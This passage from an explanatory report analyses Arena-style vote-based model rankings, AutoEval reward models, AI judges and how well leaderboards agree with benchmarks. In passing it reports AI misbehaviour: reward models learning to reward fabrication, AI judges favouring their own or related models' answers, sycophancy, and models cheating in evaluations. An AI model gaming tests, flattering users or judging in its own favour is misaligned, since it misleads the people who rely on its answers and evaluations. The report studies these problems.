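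Software could check the answers for factual errors and show the visitor the results before the vote. Arena's factuality ranking combines its labels with the votes only after voting, and it treats all errors alike. A visitor who saw the labels first could disregard a trivial error and reject an answer that contained a dangerous one. But visitors might trust a label even when the software was wrong. A trial would have to show the labels to only some visitors, then compare both groups' votes with careful human checks.

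### Voting after using the result

Users can test some answers by using them. In Code Arena, Arena's section for web development, two unnamed models each build a website or app from the same prompt, and the user tries both before voting. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,858 of these comparisons from July 2026. Users spent an average of 230 seconds with the two results, and half spent more than 188. The data leave out anyone who took less than one minute or more than ten, so typical voters may be quicker.

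A voter can notice in three minutes that a button doesn't work or that a game character falls through the floor, but not that the app stores passwords unprotected or slows down when a thousand customers use it. The websites averaged 1,940 lines of code, which hardly any voter would read.

*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer. Correctness mattered most to voters, but they also preferred agents that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes over others that completed about as much of the task. Votes can therefore partly reflect an agent's conduct when people can see it. Voters may also favour an agent that visibly corrects an error over one that makes none.

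A site could also ask users again after a week, when they might know whether the recipe worked or the landlord accepted the letter. That would reveal errors that a quick trial can't. But many users wouldn't reply, and those with a strong complaint might be the most likely to.

### AutoEval: predicting the votes

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to give new models a score before enough people have voted. It uses a reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and gives the answer a single number. Arena trained it on millions of votes and describes four steps for scoring a new model:

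1. Take real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Have the reward model score both answers, and convert the difference into a probability that voters would prefer the new one.
4. Combine these predicted votes with the human votes on other models, and calculate Arena scores as usual.

The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the resulting score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes have come in.

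Arena tested AutoEval using a reward model trained only on votes up to the end of April 2026. For more than 40 models released later, the rank correlation between AutoEval scores and live scores was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval matched the live scores on which was better over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always matched.

This is impressive because single votes are hard to predict. In the Code Arena battles, the best automated judges matched the human vote only about 70% of the time. Errors on single votes largely cancel out over thousands of battles, unless they consistently favour the same model.

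### What a judge trained on votes learns

Errors that voters share don't cancel out, and training passes them on to the reward model. For each battle, a typical reward model adjusts its scores s to make this loss smaller:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(s_winner − s_loser))))

The formula contains nothing about truth. The "winner" is whichever answer the voter chose.

In the earlier case, voters prefer a fabricated answer to "I don't know" 60% of the time. A reward model trained on many such battles minimizes its loss by scoring the fabrication ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher, because that gap reproduces the 60%. More votes only bring the gap closer to 0.41. The reward model will also score fabrications higher when it evaluates new models that no person has judged.

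Hidden errors work in a similar way. If voters notice a missing clause one time in five and otherwise choose at random, the complete answer wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score complete answers higher by the same 0.41. If voters always noticed, the gap would keep growing during training. The reward model can smooth out individual carelessness, but nothing in the votes leads it to penalise the omission more than a 60% win rate implies.

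AutoEval's close match with live scores is also evidence that it misses the same things voters miss, because a judge that corrected voters' mistakes would agree with them less.

Because Arena chooses the prompts, it could run AutoEval only on long contracts or medical questions, which are scarce in ordinary traffic. But the reward model would still score the answers by the features that had won votes before. It also needs regular retraining, since users' expectations change and the differences between leading models become subtler.

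A judge that imitates voters is also useful for training. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, with five million votes and a set of explicit criteria, and that the model reached second place in the live text-to-image ranking. Optimizing for predicted votes can evidently improve a model's ranking among real voters. Explicit criteria may be one way to reward qualities that votes alone might miss.

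### Agents that try out the software

Reading code is a poor way to find out whether a game is playable. Chi and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, had AI agents operate the apps being judged. An agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this for up to 30 steps. A judge then receives a recording of the session along with the code.

In the 6,858 Code Arena battles, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human vote 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the recording. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't improve. Seeing the program run helped most with simulations and games, where a still image shows little.

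A second experiment tested whether judges could recognise working and broken features in 222 versions of games. One requirement might be that a character can stand on platforms.

| | Code only | Operating the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken features recognised | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working features recognised | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

This is a gain on the second and third conditions, because a fault that was invisible in the code becomes visible on the screen. Even with a list of the features to test, the agents still missed about 29% of the broken ones. Finding faults without such a list was much harder.

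Chi and colleagues built the test set from users' complaints, so each fault in it is one that a user had noticed. The results show that agents can take over some of the checking that users already do, but not whether agents find faults that users overlook, such as a security hole or a wrong tax rule.

The main obstacle is that the agent needs a new model call at every step. Planning all the steps in advance takes only one call, but the agent then can't react to what happens. Clicking at random takes even less computation, and it helped somewhat on ordinary websites but much less in games.

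### AI judges and their own answers

An AI judge that hasn't been trained on votes could notice errors that voters miss, but it may favour its own answers. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of its battles, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 68%.

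In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model favoured its own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

A good model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so its ratings should be compared with those of other judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) asked ten judges to rate selections made by themselves and other models. Seven rated their own higher on average, but the study found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, and nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. A selection may carry less of a model's recognisable style than text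 the model wrote.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, likewise found that much of judges' preference for their own answers (self-preference) is justified because those answers are better, but that a harmful part remains where the judge is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers an explanation for such cases. A judge that wrongly dates a treaty to 1871 will approve that date in any model's answer, not only its own. Accounting for this could remove up to 89.6% of the error in measurements of self-preference.

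When a model judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may be recognising its own style or repeating its own mistake, but the cause makes little difference to the ranking because the wrong answer gains a vote either way.

An organiser could forbid models to judge their own answers, but that may not be enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found that judges also favour "student" models related to them, such as those trained on the judge's outputs. This bias is harder to detect because the two models can have different names and developers.

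Choosing the judge that agrees most often with people doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* points out that two judges with similar agreement rates can have quite different biases. One might overrate long answers, while the other might overrate answers from models related to it. A panel of judges from unrelated companies would reduce the influence of any one judge, but would not correct a mistake they all share.

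### The changes compared

The table rates each change by whether it helps with the five conditions. "Tested" means somebody has published results from a trial, which may have been small or outside Arena.

| Change | Status | Prompts call for the trait | Answer shows it | Voter detects it | Voter values it | Arises often enough | Cost and new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompts | Tested | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Low cost; fewer votes and wider margins |
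| Ranking for each prompt | Tested | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Moderate cost; unreliable for unusual prompts |
| Expert voters | Tested | Partly | No | Partly, if they check | Partly | No | High cost; small samples |
| Balanced paid voters | Tested | No | No | No | Partly | No | About £9 an hour; less personal interest in the answer |
| Separate votes for each trait | Tested | No | No | No | Partly | No | Longer ballots; many ties and low agreement |
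| Written reasons | Proposed | No | No | Partly | No | No | More effort; fewer volunteers |
| Absolute ratings | Tested | No | No | No | No | No | Low cost; reveal shared flaws, but people use scales differently |
| Voter checks facts first | Tested | No | No | Yes, for public facts | Partly | No | Three to five minutes per vote |
| Software shows fact-check first | Proposed | No | No | Yes, for public facts | Partly | No | Search costs; voters may trust wrong labels |
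| Vote after a short trial | Tested | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | A few minutes per vote; misses hidden faults |
| Vote after a week | Proposed | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Slow; many users won't reply |
| AutoEval | Tested | Yes, if Arena selects them | No | No | No | Yes, if Arena selects them | Fast; copies voters' errors and becomes outdated |
| Agents operate the software | Tested | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | High cost; agents miss many faults |
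| General AI judges | Tested | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Fast; favour their own and related models' answers |

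## How far vote-based rankings agree with targeted tests

Arena's rankings agree fairly well with tests of general ability when the comparison includes both strong and weak models. Agreement is lower among the leading models, and on some traits there may be none. Most published comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier, and few examine one trait at a time.

### What a rank correlation measures

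A rank correlation expresses how similar two orderings of the same models are. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The most common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and adds up the squares. For n models, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose that Arena and a benchmark rank the same ten models like this:

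| Arena rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rank | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| d² | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 26, so the correlation over all ten models is 1 − 156/990, or 0.84, which most people would call strong agreement. For the top five alone, it is 1 − 156/120, or −0.30. Someone who wants the best model is choosing among those five, and the correlation of 0.84 doesn't help them pick one.

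Another version, Kendall's correlation, compares the lists one pair of models at a time, which makes it easier to see where the 0.84 comes from. It is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the lists agree on 39 of them, which gives 0.73. They agree on every pair that includes a model outside the top five, but on only four of the ten pairs within the top five, which gives −0.20 for those five models. Since the same ranks produce 0.84 on one measure and 0.73 on the other, figures from studies that use different measures aren't directly comparable.

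About a third of all random orderings of five models would give a rank correlation of −0.30 or lower, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark and the voters favor opposite qualities. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true value is near zero. The same formula gives 0.33 for ten models and 0.50 for five. Adding weaker models makes the correlation more precise, but it then mostly measures whether both rankings separate strong models from weak ones, which is an easier test.

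### Early comparisons with benchmarks

The broadest comparison, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), is now dated. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues collected results from more than 40 benchmarks up to January 2024 and calculated Kendall correlations on 20 randomly chosen models. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the share of pairs of models that both lists put in the same order, ignoring ties.

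| Benchmark | What it consists of | Correlation with Arena | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, graded by an AI judge | 0.87 | 94% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Everyday instructions, with an AI judge comparing answers | 0.82 | 91% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.76 | 88% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 0.72 | 86% |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams for people | 0.66 | 83% |
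| Open LLM Leaderboard | An average of several tests | 0.36 | 68% |

The two benchmarks that agree most closely with Arena both use an AI judge to grade open-ended answers, much as a voter would. They may agree partly because they share Arena's biases. If the judge scores long answers higher, as voters do, its ranking will match Arena's more closely without either being more accurate. *LiveBench* (2024) avoids this by marking answers against known solutions, so style can't affect the score. It found broadly similar trends to Arena's, but some models were noticeably stronger on one than on the other.

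Perlitz and colleagues also found that agreement between benchmarks depends heavily on how many models a study includes and which ones. The correlation between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. When they picked models with neighbouring ranks instead of random ones, the benchmarks agreed less and almost never agreed on the top three. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and reporting agreement within smaller groups of similar models.

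None of these six benchmarks isolates a trait that short battles fail to measure, such as careful reading of long documents, declining to answer when unsure, or conduct as an agent. Their correlations with Arena show that votes and exam scores gave broadly similar rankings of which models were more capable, but a high correlation with MMLU can't show that voters notice invented sources.

### Human preferences, area by area

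Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, broke human preferences down by area. They had 2,104 paid annotators, rather than Arena voters, compare conversations with a Llama 2 model and with GPT-3.5 and mark their preference on a seven-point scale. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. The researchers then correlated the average preferences with scores on 160 standard benchmarks.

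In most areas, annotators preferred the models with better benchmark scores. Their preferences on writing help and open questions had little relation to most benchmarks. On safety, and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, models that did better on benchmarks tended to do worse with annotators. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily in these areas, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

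The study used many annotators but only four models, all from the Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size. Any two scores that improve with size will therefore correlate. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so even if the 160 benchmarks were unrelated to human preferences, about seven of them would match a given human ranking perfectly by chance. The researchers report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but three is the most that four models can produce.

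The negative result on safety runs against the general trend, which suggests that a correlation averaged over all areas can hide traits with the opposite relationship. Four models are too few to establish how strong that effect is.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A safety benchmark can agree with Arena simply because more capable models score higher on both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

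Ren and colleagues classed Arena as an "alignment" benchmark because it measures how well answers match people's preferences. Its correlation with the general capability score was 0.62, nearly as high as the capability tests' average correlation with one another (0.675).

Their main results relate each benchmark to capability and don't compare Arena with the other safety benchmarks directly. But two known correlations limit what the third can be. If r is Arena's correlation with capability and s is a safety benchmark's, then the correlation between Arena and that benchmark must lie within this range:

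r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

The next table applies this to five of the benchmarks, with r = 0.62. On each benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. The limits are exact only if all three figures cover the same models, but some of the 26 models may have had no Arena score.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability | Possible correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
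| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.05 to 0.96 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.94 to 0.55 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −0.67 | −1.00 to 0.17 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.92 to −0.16 |

The range for TruthfulQA is so wide that we can conclude very little from it, because two rankings can both follow capability closely and still be almost unrelated to each other. The sycophancy row is more informative. Among these models, a high Arena rank could have gone with slightly less sycophancy at best, and may well have gone with more. If capability were the only link between the two, the correlation would be about −0.41. That fits the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, but it can be explained without a preference for flattery, since more capable models of that period were more sycophantic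 and voters liked more capable models.

Voters' behavior isn't needed to explain the negative figure for biological weapons, since a model that knows more biology will usually answer more questions correctly, including dangerous ones.

These models are from 2024, and developers have since worked on several of these problems, so the pattern could have changed. This is especially true of sycophancy, which depends heavily on training.

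### A general alignment factor

Ren and colleagues found that different safety traits can move in opposite directions as models improve. In February 2026, Petrova and Burden reported a more encouraging pattern in newer models. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from protecting private data to accepting a shutdown. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. Across all pairs of behaviours, 95.3% of the correlations were positive, and the average was 0.54.

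A single underlying dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variation in the scores, and the next largest accounted for 7.8%. Petrova and Burden call the first dimension a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in intelligence tests. If this factor is real, a few well-chosen tests could predict how a model behaves in many other situations.

They compared this factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, but not with Arena scores. For the 19 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.72, so capability could explain about half of the variation in alignment (0.72² = 0.52). Since Arena's ranking also follows capability to some extent, it probably agrees with the alignment scores more often than it would by chance. A buyer would need a separate test to see the other half of the variation.

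The factor itself warrants caution because the study has fewer models than behaviours. The 24 models also come from only nine developers, and models from the same developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the behaviours may correlate only because developers train for all of them at once.

Even a strong general factor leaves large exceptions. GPT-4o ranked 12th overall with an average of 3.69 out of 5, but scored only 1.67 on protecting privacy, the most common weakness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first overall but scored only 3.36 against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't fit the factor, and it tended slightly in the opposite direction.

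Models that are close in Arena's general ranking can perform very differently on a targeted test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in that ranking in December 2025, but Opus passed 89.9% of Petrova and Burden's scenarios and Grok passed 66.7%. Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favor. But when judge models from OpenAI and Google scored a shared set of transcripts, they gave Claude models about the same advantage over other models as Opus did.

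Arena's factuality audit is consistent with these results, though it doesn't compare the two models directly. It found that the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4, while Opus 4.5 remained the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. One pair of models can't establish a correlation, and their settings may have differed between tests, but the pair does show that two models can tie in votes and still differ by 23 percentage points on a test of conduct.

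### Arena's rankings compared with each other

Arena's own rankings allow a better comparison in one respect, because several of them use the same platform and some use the same answers. The factuality audit used ordinary battles, so different prompts can't explain the weak correlation between factuality and votes. Either voters were rewarding other qualities, or the automatic fact-checking was wrong often enough to hide the agreement. Since Arena calibrated its checks, the first explanation seems more likely to explain most of the weak correlation.

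The agent and alignment rankings use different tasks and scoring from Text Arena. The next table compares the main developers' results. The factuality column shows how scores change when factuality counts for more, and the alignment column lists the models that Arena named among the leaders at launch.

| Developer | Factuality, July 2026 | Alignment Index, October 2026 | Best place on the Coding Index, 22 November 2026 |
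|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Falls or stays level | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st |
| Google | Falls or stays level | None named | 4th |
| OpenAI | Rises or stays level | GPT-6.1 Sol | 6th |
| xAI | Rises or stays level | Grok 4.7 | Outside the top 15 |

The table can't show how closely the rankings correlate, because the dates and models differ. But no developer stands out in every column. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Text Arena on 22 November but was only 7th on the Coding Index that day. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the leaders on alignment, was 13th on the Coding Index at its highest effort setting. The rankings do sometimes agree, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 24th on both the Coding Index and Text Arena's mid-November table.

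Arena also ranks the models in its Coding Index by Task Completion alone. For the ten leading entries on the index, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The rankings aren't independent, because Task Completion is one of the four signals that make up the index. Some models' positions still differ considerably. GPT-6.1 Terra is 9th on the index and 13th on Task Completion, while Meta's Muse Wonder Full is 18th on the index and 10th on Task Completion.

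Choosing the ten models by their index rank also affects the correlation. It leaves out models that did exceptionally well on Task Completion but poorly on the other signals, and including the rest of the 69 could raise or lower the figure.

### When the benchmark is at fault

Someone who trusts votes can reply that a low correlation may be due to flaws in the benchmark, and benchmarks do have serious problems. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* summarised Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

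Contamination, where test questions end up in training data, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A can answer 70% of a test's questions without having memorised any, and model B can answer 64%, but B has also memorised a fifth of the questions. B then scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.64, or about 71%, and overtakes A. If both had memorised the same fifth, A would score 76% and still lead, so contamination distorts rankings mainly when it affects some models more than others. Developers may also train for the kind of task a benchmark contains without seeing its questions.

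Scores on tests that give models tools can also overstate ability if nobody checks the transcripts for the kind of cheating that AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* documented in July 2026.

Sometimes the way a team runs a test changes the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own runs of several benchmarks with results from HELM, Stanford's collection of standard tests. The two agreed closely on some benchmarks, including a set of school mathematics problems. On others they often disagreed about whether a model had answered correctly, and in some cases one set-up consistently marked more answers correct. Since two runs of the same benchmark can give different results, we should not expect a benchmark to match Arena perfectly.

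Benchmarks also become less useful for separating models when scores are near the maximum. In some of the close pairs of leading models in *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), both models answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly, and their scores differed by one answer. A score of 95% on 180 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a one-answer difference is almost no evidence that one model is better. Arena's thousands of votes per model may well separate such a pair more reliably, at least on what voters like.

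Noise of this kind lowers a correlation even when two rankings measure the same quality. If a ranking's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, then approximately:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation between Arena and a benchmark were 0.90, Arena's reliability were 0.95, and the benchmark's were 0.60 because the models are so close, the observed correlation would be only about 0.68. Perlitz and colleagues found that pooling several benchmarks helps. *Balance of Benchmarks* likewise predicted the ranking of closely matched models on a new benchmark better when it used eight other benchmarks instead of four.

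So a low correlation alone can't show that voters missed something, because the benchmark may be faulty. That objection is weaker when different kinds of evidence point to the same weakness in voting, as they do for factuality. Arena's audit, the experts who rejudged early battles and the study of citations all suggest that voters overlook errors, and they don't share one set of exam questions. Even if a benchmark is wrong about a model, the votes can be wrong about it too.

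### Comparing both with results outside the test

A third measurement, closer to what users want, can help settle which ranking is more useful for a given purpose. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. It ranked 12 models on its benchmark and again on changes that real organisations had made, some in randomized trials. It then counted how often different rankings identified the better forecaster of the real changes.

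| Ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| RehearsalBench | 89% |
| Price per output token | 67% |
| Text Arena (11 of the 12 models) | 60% |

Text Arena's ranking correctly predicted the better forecaster in 33 of 55 pairs of models (60%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ranking the models by price, with the most expensive first, was more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Random orderings of 11 models have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on this measure, so Text Arena's result is consistent with both guessing and a moderate ability to predict forecasting skill.

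The benchmark's 89% is harder to explain by luck, but the researchers built it for exactly this task, so its advantage isn't surprising. Its Spearman correlation with the results on real changes was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. The models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes had nearly equal scores, so even a perfect benchmark could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

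A targeted benchmark therefore looks like a better guide than general votes for choosing a model to forecast the effects of business decisions. This may not hold for other uses. A ranking of models by forecasting skill might do badly at predicting which one people would choose to edit a letter.

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with work that its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they graded by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. They write that high benchmark scores may not carry over to such work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and often measure progress over older models instead of comparing models with people, and because some models have in effect been trained for the tests.

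A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable.

Arena's agent rankings from the same month let us compare these two models and their predecessors on three kinds of evidence. The row for real work combines Epoch's October and November rounds.

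| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 164 | 166 | Nearly tied | Nearly tied |
| Arena Coding Index | 1,263 | 1,279 | 1,487 | 1,313 |
| Arena Task Completion (coding) | 1,243 | 1,298 | 1,338 | 1,277 |
| Epoch's real tasks | 65% | 65% | 82% | 65% |

For the newer pair, Arena's ranking, which is based largely on users' reactions, agreed with Epoch's careful grading better than the benchmark index did. Arena's users and Epoch's graders both favoured Fable by a clear margin, while the index had the two models nearly level. However, the users were judging finished work in long sessions, so this isn't evidence that votes on short answers would agree as well. If the November round was about as large as October's, the 17-point gap amounts to less than two complete tasks, and a few unusual tasks could account for much of it.

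The results for the older pair are less clear. Arena's users rated GPT-6 Astra higher on completing tasks, while Epoch's graders rated the two models equal. An overall index can also hide opposite results in different fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but 3 points behind on software benchmarks. Much of its overall lead came from mathematics, where it had set a record. Astra was ahead on Arena's Coding Index, however, so a company choosing between the two for programming would have had to try both on its own code.
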